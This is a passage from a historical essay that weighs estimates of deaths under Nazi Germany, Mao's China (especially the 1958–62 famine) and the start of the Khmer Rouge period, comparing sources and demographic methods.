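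The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes about 2.7 million Jewish deaths to the killing centres, 2 million to shootings and related massacres in more than 1,500 places, 800,000 to 1 million to conditions and violence in ghettos and other camps, and at least 250,000 to violence elsewhere, including on forced marches. Snyder thinks the Germans shot at least as many Jews as they gassed. The number shot is less certain than the number gassed.

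### The killing rate in 1942

Operation Reinhard was the campaign to murder the Jews of German-occupied Poland, mainly at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. It lasted from March 1942 to November 1943 and killed about 1.7 million people. The Nazis destroyed nearly all of its records, and historians usually gave the deaths by year, which hid how much the rate of killing varied within each year.

In 2019 the mathematical biologist Lewi Stone published a reconstruction of the daily rate of killing. As Stone explains in Scientific American's *A Biologist Reconstructs the Grotesque Efficiency of the Nazis' Killing Machine*, the Israeli historian Yitzhak Arad had compiled tables of the trains to the three camps. Stone digitised these tables, which cover some 480 deportations (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Almost everyone aboard was killed within hours of arrival, so each train's date and the number of people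 on it show roughly how many people the staff killed and when. Stone also included shootings outside the camps, which are not in the railway data.

The killing peaked in August, September and October 1942, at about 450,000 people a month, or 15,000 a day. Roughly a quarter of all Holocaust deaths occurred in those three months. The killing rate rose after 23 July, when, according to an SS officer, Hitler "ordered all action speeded up". After the peak, the rate collapsed because few Jews remained alive in the area.

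The daily pattern depends on the accuracy of Arad's figures for the number of people on each train. The Höfle telegram, a German message that British codebreakers intercepted in January 1943 and historians recognised only in 2000, provides an independent check. It gives the number of victims at each Reinhard camp for 1942, although Stone says its accuracy needs more research. Snyder and USHMM both estimate about 435,000 deaths at Belzec, but they still disagree about Treblinka, where Snyder gives about 781,000 and USHMM about 925,000.

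Stone compared the peak with the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists killed about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi, in 100 days. Many scholars had called the Rwandan genocide the fastest of the century. By Stone's count, the Nazis killed 14,700 people a day over a similar period, against 8,000 a day in Rwanda. Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, replies that a larger group can suffer more deaths a day simply because it is larger. He divides the deaths by person-months (one person alive for one month). On this measure, 396 Tutsi died per 1,000 person-months, compared with 223 Jews in August to October 1942.

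Both calculations are sound, but Stone's rate measures how many people the killers could murder in a day, while Tammes's measures the danger to each member of the group. Tammes's figure is an average for Jews across Europe, including many whom the deportations did not reach until 1944, so it understates the danger to a Jew in occupied Poland in the autumn of 1942.

### Counting the Jewish dead

Researchers have counted the Jewish victims in two largely independent ways. They can subtract the survivors in each country from its pre-war Jewish population, allowing for emigration, or they can add up the deaths in reports on transports, camps, ghettos and shootings. Yad Vashem's *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust* describes both. The sociologist Jacob Lestchinsky compared pre-war and post-war populations and got 5,957,000. Jacob Robinson, who thought adding up the wartime reports was the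 simplest method, got 5,820,960. Yad Vashem's own table, which specialists compiled country by country, gives 5.6 to 5.9 million.

The best-known lower figure is 5.1 million, from Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews*. Yad Vashem points out that Hilberg started from Jewish populations in 1937, while Lestchinsky used those of 1939. The different starting years cannot fully explain Hilberg's lower figure, because he also got 5.1 million by adding up deaths in the camps, ghettos and killing sites. He must also have counted fewer deaths in at least some of those places.

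Later evidence favours a higher total. The Algemeiner's *Names of 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust* (2025) reports that Yad Vashem has identified five million victims by name and hopes to recover another 250,000 names with the help of AI. If Hilberg's total were right, only about 100,000 victims would remain unidentified. That is hard to believe, because many communities in the east were destroyed, leaving almost nobody to register the dead. Unless the list contains many duplicates, the true number is closer to six million than to five.

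The records are much better for some countries than for others. In Norway, where about 1,700 Jews lived before the war, researchers can put the death toll at 762. Poland lost 2.9 to 3 million Jews and the Soviet Union 1 to 1.1 million, and these two countries account for most of the uncertainty. After the war, Polish survivors who travelled in search of relatives often registered with several communities, which inflates the survivor count and lowers the estimate of deaths. Some hidden children grew up as Christians and were never counted as survivors, which has the opposite effect. Yad Vashem suspects that, on balance, its figure for Polish survivors is too high.

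Border changes can also cause double counting. Yad Vashem counts the Jews of eastern Poland, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1939, as Polish. Gerlach uses the borders of May 1941 and includes them in his Soviet figures. Adding Yad Vashem's Polish total to Gerlach's Soviet total would therefore count them twice.

The Jewish death toll is more certain than any total for Stalin's victims. The size of the Jewish communities was known fairly well, and the Nazis killed such a large share of their members that normal mortality has little effect on the estimate. Historians don't have to choose a baseline death rate or decide whether a policy was merely reckless. Germany's defeat also opened its archives to its enemies almost at once, whereas the Soviet police archives stayed closed to Western scholars until around the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Prosecutors at Nuremberg and later trials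 used German documents to convict those who wrote them.

The German records have gaps. About Holocaust, an educational website, notes that German officials compiled statistics of murdered Jews for 1942 and 1943 but stopped in the last year and a half of the war. They later destroyed many camp records, but some survived because officials had routinely made several copies.

### The starvation of Soviet prisoners of war

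After the Jews, captured Soviet soldiers were the largest group of victims. USHMM's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War* estimates that 3.3 million of the roughly 5.7 million captured died. It subtracts three groups from the total: 930,000 whom the German army reported still in custody in January 1945, about a million whom the army had released to serve as auxiliaries, and about half a million who had escaped or been freed by the Soviet army.

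An error in any of the four numbers changes the result. If 700,000 prisoners had escaped or regained their freedom instead of 500,000, the toll would be about 3.1 million. Gerlach and Snyder both use a round 3 million, so the published range is fairly narrow. Some records were never made. The historian Christian Streit writes in *Stellungnahme zum Antrag BT-Drucksache 18/2694*, a statement to the German parliament, that the high command forbade camps in the army's zone to register prisoners by name. It gave that order on 26 June 1941, four days into the invasion, to keep losses out of the files.

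Many prisoners received no more than 700 calories a day, some of it as bread made from sugar-beet husks and straw flour. They lived in holes they had dug in the ground, and in the winter of 1941 typhoid, dysentery and cold killed prisoners weakened by hunger. In September 1941 Hermann Göring, who directed the economic exploitation of the conquered territory, demanded that the army feed only prisoners who worked. The army's quartermaster general carried out the demand.

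Streit argues that the army's failing supply lines that autumn do not explain the deaths of Soviet prisoners, because prisoners died in huge numbers even where supply was not a problem. By April 1942, 47% of those held inside Germany and 85% of those held in the General Government, the main part of occupied Poland, were dead. Of the 231,000 British and American prisoners in German hands, 3.6% died. Planners had decided before the invasion to feed Germans from the conquered lands, and they expected tens of millions of people to starve as a result.

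Streit counts 600,000 prisoner deaths by October 1941 and two million by early February 1942. That is roughly 11,000 to 15,000 a day, depending on the starting date in October. For those three or four months, German camps killed prisoners, mostly through hunger, cold and disease, nearly as fast as Operation Reinhard killed Jews at its peak.

German units also shot prisoners of war. The Gestapo, the secret police, searched the camps for Jews, communist officials and educated people, and had at least 140,000 of them killed. Some estimates are as high as 500,000. Yad Vashem counts the Jewish soldiers among them as Holocaust victims, so the toll for prisoners of war overlaps slightly with the toll for Jews.

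Conditions improved somewhat from the end of October 1941, once German leaders realised the war would be long and they needed workers. Streit finds no humanitarian motive at any stage. He stresses that the policy was not Hitler's alone, since many generals shared Hitler's hatred of communists and Jews and cared only about winning quickly. Deaths rose again in 1943 as years of hunger and overwork took effect.

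### Civilians, Roma and disabled people

The count is least reliable for Soviet and Polish civilians. USHMM's current table lists around 1.8 million non-Jewish Polish victims but has no row for Soviet civilians. Statista's *Estimated number of victims of the Holocaust and Nazi crimes against humanity* gives seven million Soviet civilian victims, of whom nearly six million were not Jewish.

The killings that historians can identify separately add up to far less. According to Snyder, the German army deliberately starved about a million people in Leningrad and 100,000 in Ukrainian cities, and German forces killed about 350,000 people in Belarus during operations against guerrillas behind their lines, whom they called partisans. These deaths come to about 1.5 million. The higher total probably includes people who died of hunger and disease under the occupation without a specific order to kill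 them. Whether such deaths count as democide depends on how far the occupier was to blame for conditions in a country it was stripping of food. Some of the people killed in the operations against partisans may have been armed, so the 350,000 may include deaths that were not democide.

Soviet politics made the evidence less reliable. Stalin insisted on describing murdered Jews simply as citizens, and the Soviet authorities suppressed a *Black Book* of German crimes against Jews. Later Russian claims have often treated Ukrainian and Belarusian dead as Russians. By Snyder's figures, the Germans killed about one in 25 civilians in Russia, one in ten in Ukraine and one in five in Belarus.

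Statista puts Poland's wartime losses at up to six million and attributes almost all of them to genocide. That would mean nearly three million non-Jewish victims rather than 1.8 million. But some of Poland's dead belong in Stalin's total, because the Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland from 1939 to 1941 and shot or deported many people there.

USHMM estimates that 250,000 to 500,000 Roma were killed, proportionally the widest range for any large group except Soviet civilians. Much of the evidence is local. In 1944, a commission investigating German crimes in Chernihiv, Ukraine, reported that the Germans had shot the city's Roma in the spring of 1942. Gerlach accepts that the massacre happened, killing about 2,000 people, but dates it to June or August.

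The Nazis killed 250,000 to 300,000 disabled people, including at least 10,000 children. Gerlach estimates that about 180,000 of the victims were German. Figures as low as 70,000 count only patients killed in the central "euthanasia" programme and leave out later killings and those outside Germany.

| Victims | Estimated deaths | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 5.1–6.0 million | Population counts, transport records, reports by shooting units |
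| Soviet prisoners of war | 3.0–3.3 million | German army figures for captures, releases and survivors |
| Soviet civilians, non-Jewish | 1.5 to nearly 6 million | Records of sieges and reprisals; estimates of population loss |
| Polish civilians, non-Jewish | 1.8 to nearly 3 million | Estimates of population loss, German records |
| Serbs killed by the Ustaša | More than 310,000 | Demographic and archival research |
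| Roma | 250,000–500,000 | German records, local investigations |
| Disabled people | 250,000–300,000 | Programme and institutional records |

The Ustaša were the fascist rulers of Croatia, a German ally, so whether to include their victims in a count of Nazi killing is a matter of judgement. Gerlach adds perhaps 300,000 deaths among the 12 million people whom Germany took as forced labourers, but the Polish and Soviet rows already include many of these deaths. The Nazi regime also killed tens of thousands of German political opponents, about 1,700 Jehovah's Witnesses, and hundreds or possibly thousands of men it accused of homosexuality.

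Estimates of the total killed across all victim groups vary mainly because historians define deliberate killing differently. Snyder (2011), in *Hitler vs. Stalin*, gives about 11 million. A passage from his book *Bloodlands*, quoted by Holocaust Controversies (2010), raises this to perhaps 12 million by adding foreseeable deaths from famine, ethnic cleansing and long stays in camps. Kay (2021), in *Empire of Destruction*, gives about 13 million, and Gerlach's figures imply 12 to 14 million. Rummel estimated 20.9 million.

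### A toll bound up with the war

By Gerlach's count, about 97% of the regime's Jewish victims and 95% of its other victims were foreigners. The regime killed 3 to 4% of the non-Jews in the countries it occupied, but less than half a percent of non-Jewish Germans. Gerlach writes that if it had fallen in the summer of 1939, people would remember it for several thousand deaths, for imprisoning more than 100,000 political opponents, for sterilising 300,000 people by force and for driving half the Jews under its rule into exile. Many other governments of the time had killed far more people.

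Most of the regime's victims are also among the dead of the Second World War. The usual figure of 27 million Soviet war dead includes the prisoners of war, Jews and people of Leningrad whom the regime killed, so adding the Nazi toll to it would count millions twice. It would also be wrong to leave the war out of the regime's record. Hitler started the war to win land and food in the east, and before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, his officials had planned to starve the people who lived there.

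The war also ended the killing, since it took the Allied armies to bring the regime down. German officers had tried and failed to assassinate Hitler in July 1944, and some of them had taken part in mass murder themselves, including Arthur Nebe, who had commanded an Einsatzgruppe in Belarus. Prisoners were still dying on forced marches between camps as the Allies advanced. When the regime fell, it had carried out only a small part of Generalplan Ost, its plan to settle Germans in the east, which provided for the elimination of some 50 million people.

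## China under Mao

Mao Zedong ruled China from the communist victory in October 1949 until he died in September 1976. Most of the people who died because of his policies starved between 1958 and 1962, in the largest famine on record. Serious estimates of the famine's toll range from about 15 to 45 million, and the best-supported figures are close to 30 million. Executions, beatings and massacres outside the famine killed perhaps three or four million more, and the labour camps killed an unknown number. As with Stalin, the total depends mainly on how many people starved and on whether their deaths count as killings.

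### From false harvest reports to famine

In the spring of 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years by mobilising its peasants. By November, 99% of rural households had reportedly joined people's communes (Peng 1987, *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces*). A typical commune had more than 5,000 households. It owned the land, directed the work and controlled the harvest. The authorities banned private stores of grain and fed villagers in communal mess halls, which at first served large free meals. Families therefore had no food of their own when the commune ran out. The communes also made it easier for the state to collect grain, because it now dealt with one large unit instead of thousands of households.

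Local officials could win promotion by reporting record harvests, so they competed to report the largest. The 1958 crop was about 200 million tons, slightly more than the year before, but the provinces at one point reported more than 500 million. The government cut the figure to 375 million before publishing it, still almost double the actual harvest.

China's leaders concluded that they had more grain than they needed. They told communes to plant grain on only a third of their arable land, and the area under grain shrank by 14% in 1959. The smaller planting alone reduced the harvest by about 26 million tons, slightly more than the whole fall in output since 1957. The communes had also sent many of their best workers to dig coal and to smelt iron in backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless. Bad weather explains little of the first poor harvest, since natural disasters affected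 no more land in 1959 than in the good years of 1956 and 1957. Disasters were much worse in 1960 and 1961.

The false reports also raised the amount of grain the state took. Before the Leap, it had collected about a quarter of the harvest and sold some of it back to villages that were short of grain. In 1959 it collected 39.7%. After these sales, the share it kept rose from 16% to 28%. The state took 19 million tons more than in 1957, although the harvest was 25 million tons smaller.

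When communes could not deliver, officials accused the peasants of hiding grain. The government had some reason to believe this, because local leaders had often under-reported harvests in earlier years to keep more food in the village (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*). It had also weakened its ability to check reports of shortage by removing many of its statisticians in a 1957 purge of alleged "rightists".

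Most of the grain went to the cities, whose population grew from 99 million in 1957 to 131 million in 1960. Some went abroad to pay for industrial equipment, and China remained a net exporter until 1961. Exports were only about 2% of production in the late 1950s, but 2% of the 1959 harvest would have given more than 20 million people the 150 kilograms that the average villager ate in a year at the worst of the famine. The state's reserves never ran out, though they fell from 18.2 million tons in mid-1957 to 7.4 million in mid-1961.

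In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao that the Great Leap Forward was going wrong. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "right opportunists". Officials collected the autumn harvest during that campaign, when they could lose their posts or worse for admitting to a shortage. Villages ran out of stored food early in 1960, and about two-thirds of the excess deaths in the official statistics for 1958–62 occurred that year.

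The government began to respond systematically to the famine only in the summer of 1960. It sent recent migrants back to their villages to farm, cut urban rations, closed the mess halls and let peasants grow sweet potatoes for themselves. In 1961 it lowered its grain targets, released reserves and became a net importer of grain. In 1962 it handed control of work and income to small production teams.

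By then the death rate was back to normal, although grain output per person was still 22% below its level before the Leap. This is strong evidence that how the state collected and distributed food mattered more than the size of the harvest. China had no famine afterwards. The state's share of the harvest fell to about 10% by 1965 and stayed below a fifth for the next twenty years. The party kept its monopoly of power throughout, and Mao remained its chairman until his death.

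### Why grain-rich regions starved

Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still held about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,900 to do heavy labour and raise healthy children. Since many villagers starved even though there was enough food on average, it must have been very unevenly distributed among them.

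The average is probably too high. Peng reports that rural people consumed 183 kilograms of grain each in 1959 and about 150 in the following years, or roughly 1,800 and then 1,500 calories a day. Eight hundred calories seems too low a minimum for people doing farm work over several winters. But the famine was much worse in some provinces than in others. In 1960 the registered death rate was above 50 per 1,000 in Sichuan and Guizhou, but only 2.4% above normal in Heilongjiang, in the far north-east.

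During the famine, Chinese provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates than others, though in ordinary years their rates were about the same. Meng and colleagues attribute this to fixed procurement targets. The government set each region's target in advance, using harvest figures often two or more years old. It took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when a harvest failed.

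They illustrate this with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In a normal year region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20%. The government plans for the average harvest and tries to leave everyone with the same amount.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
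| Taken by the state | 106 | 29 | – |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food after a 20% fall | 94 | 107 | 134 |

After the bad harvest, the country still has 336 tons of food and needs only 300. People in Region A starve, even though their region grew the most, because its fixed quota was the largest.

To test the idea across provinces, the economists measured the gap between the harvest the government would have expected and the harvest that weather, soil and population implied. They did not rely on the output that officials reported during the Leap. Deaths rose with the gap, and the economists estimate that inflexible procurement accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths. This estimate is rough and based on nineteen provinces, but other evidence also supports the idea. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer surviving people born during the famine, even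 compared with other counties in the same province.

Political ambition made the famine worse in some provinces. The political economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee, and so could still be promoted to full membership, took about 3% more grain than full members did, a difference equal to a month's food per person. They estimate that such political zeal explains about 17% of the excess death rate.

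Death rates varied widely even within a single county, which provincial averages do not show. In *Between Life and Death*, a review of Chen Yixin's book on villages in Anhui and Jiangxi, Liu Shigu (2025) describes his own research on the 57 communes of Wuwei county in Anhui. Communes on good roads and rivers tended to lose more people, because county leaders could easily visit and press for more grain, and boats could carry it away while the water was high. Chen's interviews suggest that villages with strong family lineages and cooperative leaders survived better because they could hide grain together. In the village of Sanbaoli, 76 of 296 people were still alive in November 1960. Of the 54 who had survived without leaving, 25 belonged to the lineage branch that controlled the food.

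Another cause was the campaign against sparrows. In 1958 the government set out to exterminate them because they ate grain, although biologists warned that they also ate the insects that destroyed it. People smashed nests and banged pots until the birds dropped from exhaustion, and killed about two billion in two years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated from a model of sparrow habitat which counties had lost the most birds, then compared harvests before and after the campaign. For each standard deviation of better habitat, rice output fell by a further 5.3% and wheat by 8.7%. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to insects such as locusts, did not suffer in the same way.

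Officials expected counties that had lost their sparrows to grow more, so they raised the grain quotas there. Deaths in these counties jumped in 1960. Frank and colleagues calculate that the campaign caused about a fifth of the lost crop output and 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the total. The evidence on harvests is firmer than the evidence on deaths. For 1958 to 1961 combined, the increase in mortality is clear when they compare counties above and below the median for sparrow habitat, but not when they use the full habitat score. The 6.5% also cannot simply be added to the 32–43% for inflexible procurement, because the loss of sparrows caused deaths partly through those same quotas.

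### Counting the famine dead

The lowest serious estimates come from official death rates, which the Chinese government released only in the early 1980s. These show about 11 deaths per 1,000 people a year before the Leap and 25.4 in 1960. The excess for each year adds up to 22 per 1,000, or between 14 and 15 million deaths in a population of about 660 million.

The national figure is almost certainly too low. Peng found 14.2 million excess deaths in the registers of fourteen provinces, which had 61% of China's population. The national figure could be right only if the rest of the country had almost no excess deaths. Peng extrapolated from the provinces to 23 million for the whole country, which he called a very rough estimate.

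Other demographers corrected the registers against the censuses of 1953, 1964 and 1982. Garnaut reviews this work in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine*. The American demographer Ansley Coale showed that registrars had missed more than a third of deaths between the first two censuses. His estimate rose from 16.5 million in 1981 to about 27 million in 1984. Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated 29.5 million in 1984. Garnaut gives Judith Banister's 1987 estimate as about 27 million, but Meng and colleagues give it as 30 million.

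The estimated death toll also depends on how many deaths registrars missed before the famine. Peng cites an estimate that they recorded about 64% of deaths in 1958–62. If so, the true death rate averaged about 24 per 1,000. If the registered pre-Leap rate of 11 per 1,000 was accurate, the famine killed about 43 million people. But if registrars missed the same share of deaths before the Leap, the normal rate was about 17 and the toll was 22 or 23 million. An estimate of 30 million implies a normal rate of about 15, which is reasonable if registration got somewhat worse during the crisis and mortality would otherwise have continued to fall.

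The historian Cao Shuji estimated 32.5 million famine deaths using local histories that Chinese counties published from the 1980s. By his figures, the famine killed 18.4% of the people of Anhui but only 1.1% in neighbouring Jiangxi. Local histories have gaps, and their compilers worked under party supervision. Even so, Cao's total is close to the census-based estimates, and the agreement between these two kinds of evidence is the best reason to trust a figure of about 30 million.

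Yang Jisheng, a journalist whose father starved, put the toll at 36 million in *Tombstone* (2008). He drew on party archives and the Chinese researchers' estimates he thought most credible, including Cao's. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* uses the same total and attributes 10.3 million of the deaths to Sichuan, where Peng had found 7.5 million in the uncorrected registers.

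Frank Dikötter's estimate of at least 45 million starts from Cao's work. Dikötter compared Cao's figures with party reports for some of the same places, found that the reports often gave more deaths, and raised the national total accordingly. The archives are valuable, but he could see only some of them, and the places investigated most thoroughly may have been those where the most people died. His total also depends on the low normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 that Ó Gráda disputes.

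In an essay for the Cato Institute, an economist who went hungry in the countryside after the party labelled him a rightist estimates the death toll from population totals alone. China's population grew steadily until the end of 1958. If that growth had continued, the population would have reached 711.18 million by 1962. The official figure for that year was 658.59 million, a shortfall of more than 52 million. The economist subtracted the children who were never born, which left 36 million deaths.

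The subtraction therefore removes about 16 million births. Peng estimated that about 25 million births were lost or postponed between 1958 and 1962. Using his figure would lower the estimated death toll to about 27 or 28 million, or slightly more, since some of those children would have died in infancy anyway. The gap of 52 million is uncertain too. Garnaut notes that officials often adjusted the yearly population totals to match the 2–3% growth assumed in the economic plan. If they inflated the totals before 1958, the projection is too high.

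A few writers argue for a far lower toll. Sun Jingxian, a Chinese mathematician, claims that fewer than 2.5 million people died of causes related to malnutrition. In his account, peasants who moved to the cities and back during the Leap dropped out of the household registers and reappeared later, which made it look as if millions had died. This migration did disrupt the registers, but Garnaut objects that Sun explains a mismatch between two of the least reliable sets of figures and ignores the censuses, the fertility surveys and the recorded death rates. Even Yang Songlin, who sides with Sun, observed that the 1964 census counted fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census had, a drop that migration within China cannot explain.

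| Estimate | Excess deaths (millions) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sun Jingxian | Under 2.5 | Treats most missing people as errors in household registers |
| Official death rates | 14–15 | Registered deaths, uncorrected |
| Peng | 23 | Registers of fourteen provinces, scaled up |
| Coale, Ashton, Banister | 27–30 | Registers corrected against censuses |
| Cao Shuji | 32.5 | Local histories |
| Yang Jisheng | 36 | Party archives and other Chinese estimates |
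| Dikötter | 45 or more | Cao's total, raised after comparison with party archives |

### Executions, camps and the Cultural Revolution

The new government began killing on a large scale soon after it took power. During land reform, which it completed in most of the country by 1952, party workers organised village meetings where peasants denounced their landlords, and crowds or local courts then killed many of the accused. Most estimates of the death toll are between one and two million, but no central office kept a reliable count.

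The campaign against counter-revolutionaries began in October 1950 and was closer to Stalin's mass operations. It targeted former officials of the defeated Nationalist government, secret-society leaders, bandits and suspected spies. Early in 1951 the party leadership set a guideline of one execution per 1,000 people, and Mao urged some regions on while telling others to slow down. An internal police report from 1954, discussed in the historian Yang Kuisong's *Reconsidering the Campaign to Suppress Counterrevolutionaries* (2008), put the number of executions at 712,000, or about 1.3 per 1,000 people. Yang suspects the true number was higher, because some local officials killed first and reported later, or not at all. Some historians put it near two million. Landlords shot as counter-revolutionaries may be counted in the estimates for both campaigns.

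Much less is known about China's labour camps than about the Gulag, because the government has not opened their central records. Rummel estimated about 15 million deaths, and some other writers have gone higher. These totals multiply an assumed number of prisoners by an assumed death rate. The same method led Conquest to overestimate deaths in Soviet camps several times over, so the Chinese totals could be wrong by as much. At a death rate of 5% a year over 27 years, a constant two million prisoners would mean 2.7 million deaths, and ten million would mean 13.5 million. Estimates of excess deaths in the famine already include the many prisoners who starved during it.

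The same is true of people whom officials beat to death during the famine. Liu found disciplinary files from 1960–61 in a county archive in southern Anhui. They describe village officials binding people, hanging them up and beating them, or withholding their rations. Some of the victims died. Dikötter estimates that torture and summary killing account for at least 2.5 million of his 45 million deaths. He extrapolated that national figure from scattered investigations, so it is much less secure than the evidence that such killings were common. Officials controlled all the food, so executions were often hard to distinguish from deaths from hunger.

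Mao began the Cultural Revolution in 1966 by urging students and workers to attack party officials. Images of students humiliating their teachers have made the Red Guards, the young militants of its first months, its best-known killers. *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (2003), by the sociologists Andrew Walder and Yang Su, found that others did most of the killing in rural China. Walder and Su used about 1,500 county histories to estimate that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died there. Longer accounts tended to report more deaths, which suggests that the short ones leave many out, so they treated the recorded number as a minimum and extrapolated from the fuller histories.

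In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), Walder extended the work to 2,213 counties and cities and estimated 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths. Most of the victims were killed by the authorities rather than in fighting between rebel factions. The killing was worst from 1968 onward, when the army and new local governments restored order and hunted for hidden enemies. Relative to population, it was considerably less intense than the Great Terror in the Soviet Union.

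| Kind of death (millions) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine of 1958–62 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Land reform | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Campaign against counter-revolutionaries | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Cultural Revolution, to 1971 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| All, without the labour camps | 17.8 | 33.6 | 50.6 |

The table's central figures are rounded and rest on judgement. It leaves out the suppression of revolts in Tibet. The Tibetan government in exile has claimed that Chinese rule killed 1.2 million Tibetans, but the writer Patrick French examined its files and concluded that they did not support that number.

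### What Mao knew and intended

Nobody has found evidence that Mao planned the famine. In 1957 he warned party members against what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned the Soviet peasants against their government. The Chinese party had come to power with peasant support, so it had a strong political reason to keep the peasants alive. In the 1980s the political scientist Thomas Bernstein contrasted the Soviet and Chinese famines on these grounds and attributed the Chinese one to extraordinary mismanagement.

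Bernstein later judged Mao more harshly in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), which shows that by late autumn 1958 Mao knew that exhausting work without enough food had caused epidemics, starvation and deaths. Mao also recognised that officials drove peasants so hard because they feared being called rightists, and he demanded that the abuses stop. But after clashing with Peng Dehuai at Lushan, he revived the Leap and began a new, harsher campaign against rightists, which worsened the fear he had identified as a cause of the deaths.

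Dikötter goes further, calling the famine a direct result of herding villagers into communes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010) and presenting Mao in his book as willing to let people die. The most quoted evidence is Mao's remark at a March 1959 party meeting in Shanghai that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. Scholars who have read the remark in context reply that Mao was arguing for fewer industrial projects and used starvation as a comparison. Their reading is more convincing, since the discussion was about spreading resources too thinly. At the same meeting, however, Mao told officials that they could take up to a third of the harvest without provoking a revolt, which encouraged the ruthless collection that followed.

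Other historians think that focusing on Mao understates the responsibility of others. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) used county data on deaths, harvests and weather to dispute the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the central leadership. He agrees that weather played only a minor role and that zealotry among central leaders added significantly to the toll. But counties under the same central policy had very different death rates, which suggests that the choices of local officials mattered a good deal. The contrast between Anhui and Jiangxi supports the same conclusion, because Jiangxi's leaders carried out the Leap less zealously.

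These findings mean that local officials share the blame, but they don't reduce Mao's by much. The officials had choices, but he had dismissed the most senior of those who objected and made it dangerous for the rest to be honest. More accurate reports might have saved lives, but only if Mao had been willing to believe them. When news of mass deaths in the Xinyang district of Henan reached him in the autumn of 1960, he blamed class enemies who had supposedly seized power there.

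Ignorance and false reports partly excuse Mao for the deaths before the Lushan meeting, but they are a much weaker excuse for those in 1960, when most of the victims died. By then he had known for more than a year that the Leap could starve people, and the state was still exporting grain. His conduct fits Rummel's test of reckless disregard for life, though it falls short of an intention to kill.

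## Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, led by Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and governed the country until the Vietnamese army drove them out on 7 January 1979. Recent estimates mostly attribute between 1.5 and 2.25 million deaths to their government, out of a population of about eight million. About half of the victims probably died by violence, and the rest from hunger, illness and overwork. Stalin, Hitler and Mao each caused more deaths, but none killed as large a share of the people he ruled.

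### From the evacuation to the purges

During five years of civil war, about two million refugees had crowded into Phnom Penh. The Khmer Rouge emptied the capital and the other cities within two weeks, marching everyone into the countryside without explanation. Food was running short, but the demographer Patrick Heuveline thinks the motive was mainly political (*The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, 2001).

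The regime called the evacuees "new people" and the peasants "base people". It put both to work on the land, but the new people fared much worse. According to the CIA's early report *Kampuchea* (1980), they ate no more than 800 to 1,200 calories a day and had no immunity to rural diseases. Late in 1975 the regime moved hundreds of thousands of people a second time.

By 1976 all civilians were short of food, because the regime fed its troops first and exported some of the harvest to pay for arms. Clinics had lost their trained staff and medicines. The state decided where nearly everyone lived, worked and ate, so deaths from famine caused by policy are hard to separate from deaths in custody. Officials even killed people who ate a fish or a snail they had found, so many of the hunger deaths meet Rummel's test of reckless disregard for life.

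The executions began with soldiers, police and officials of the defeated government, and often included their relatives. Later targets included former students, street traders and people who travelled between villages without permission, according to a report by the genocide researcher Craig Etcheson for the Documentation Center of Cambodia, a research institute in Phnom Penh. The regime also singled out minorities. According to the historian Ben Kiernan's *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* (2003), it expelled about 150,000 ethnic Vietnamese in 1975 and killed nearly all who stayed. The Cham, a Muslim minority, died at about twice the rate of the Khmer majority.

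The party then turned on its own members. When a regional leader fell, the security police arrested the people who had served under him, and eventually ordinary villagers from his region too. The worst of these purges took place in the Eastern Zone, next to Vietnam, in the first half of 1978. The regime sent many of the victims to Kampong Chhnang province for execution, which may be why a province with 4% of Cambodia's people has more than 20% of the estimated dead in its mass graves.

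### Estimating deaths without a census

Cambodia counted 5.7 million people in its 1962 census and did not hold another until 1998. The Khmer Rouge kept detailed records in some prisons but no usable national register of deaths. Even at Tuol Sleng, the best-documented prison, estimates of the dead range from 15,000 to more than 20,000 because the files have gaps, according to the encyclopedia article *Khmer Rouge Victim Numbers, Estimating*.

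Demographers can instead treat excess deaths as the missing term in a sum:

Excess deaths = population in April 1975 + births − normal deaths − net emigration − population in January 1979

Kiernan starts with a population of 7.89 million, after subtracting the expelled Vietnamese. He assumes that births would have exceeded normal deaths by 1% of the population a year, which gives an expected 8.21 million people by January 1979. Other demographers had estimated 6.36 million survivors, so about 1.85 million people are missing. The historian Michael Vickery believed the starting population was 7.1 million, which would reduce the number missing to just over one million.

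The size of the population in 1975 is one of the main points of dispute. The demographer Jacques Migozzi put the population at 7.36 million in 1970, and the United Nations estimated 7.89 million in mid-1974. The CIA started from a lower figure for 1970, 7.06 million, and assumed that the civil war had killed 600,000 to 700,000 people, at least twice as many as later research suggests. It arrived at 7.4 million for April 1975, before subtracting the Vietnamese who left.

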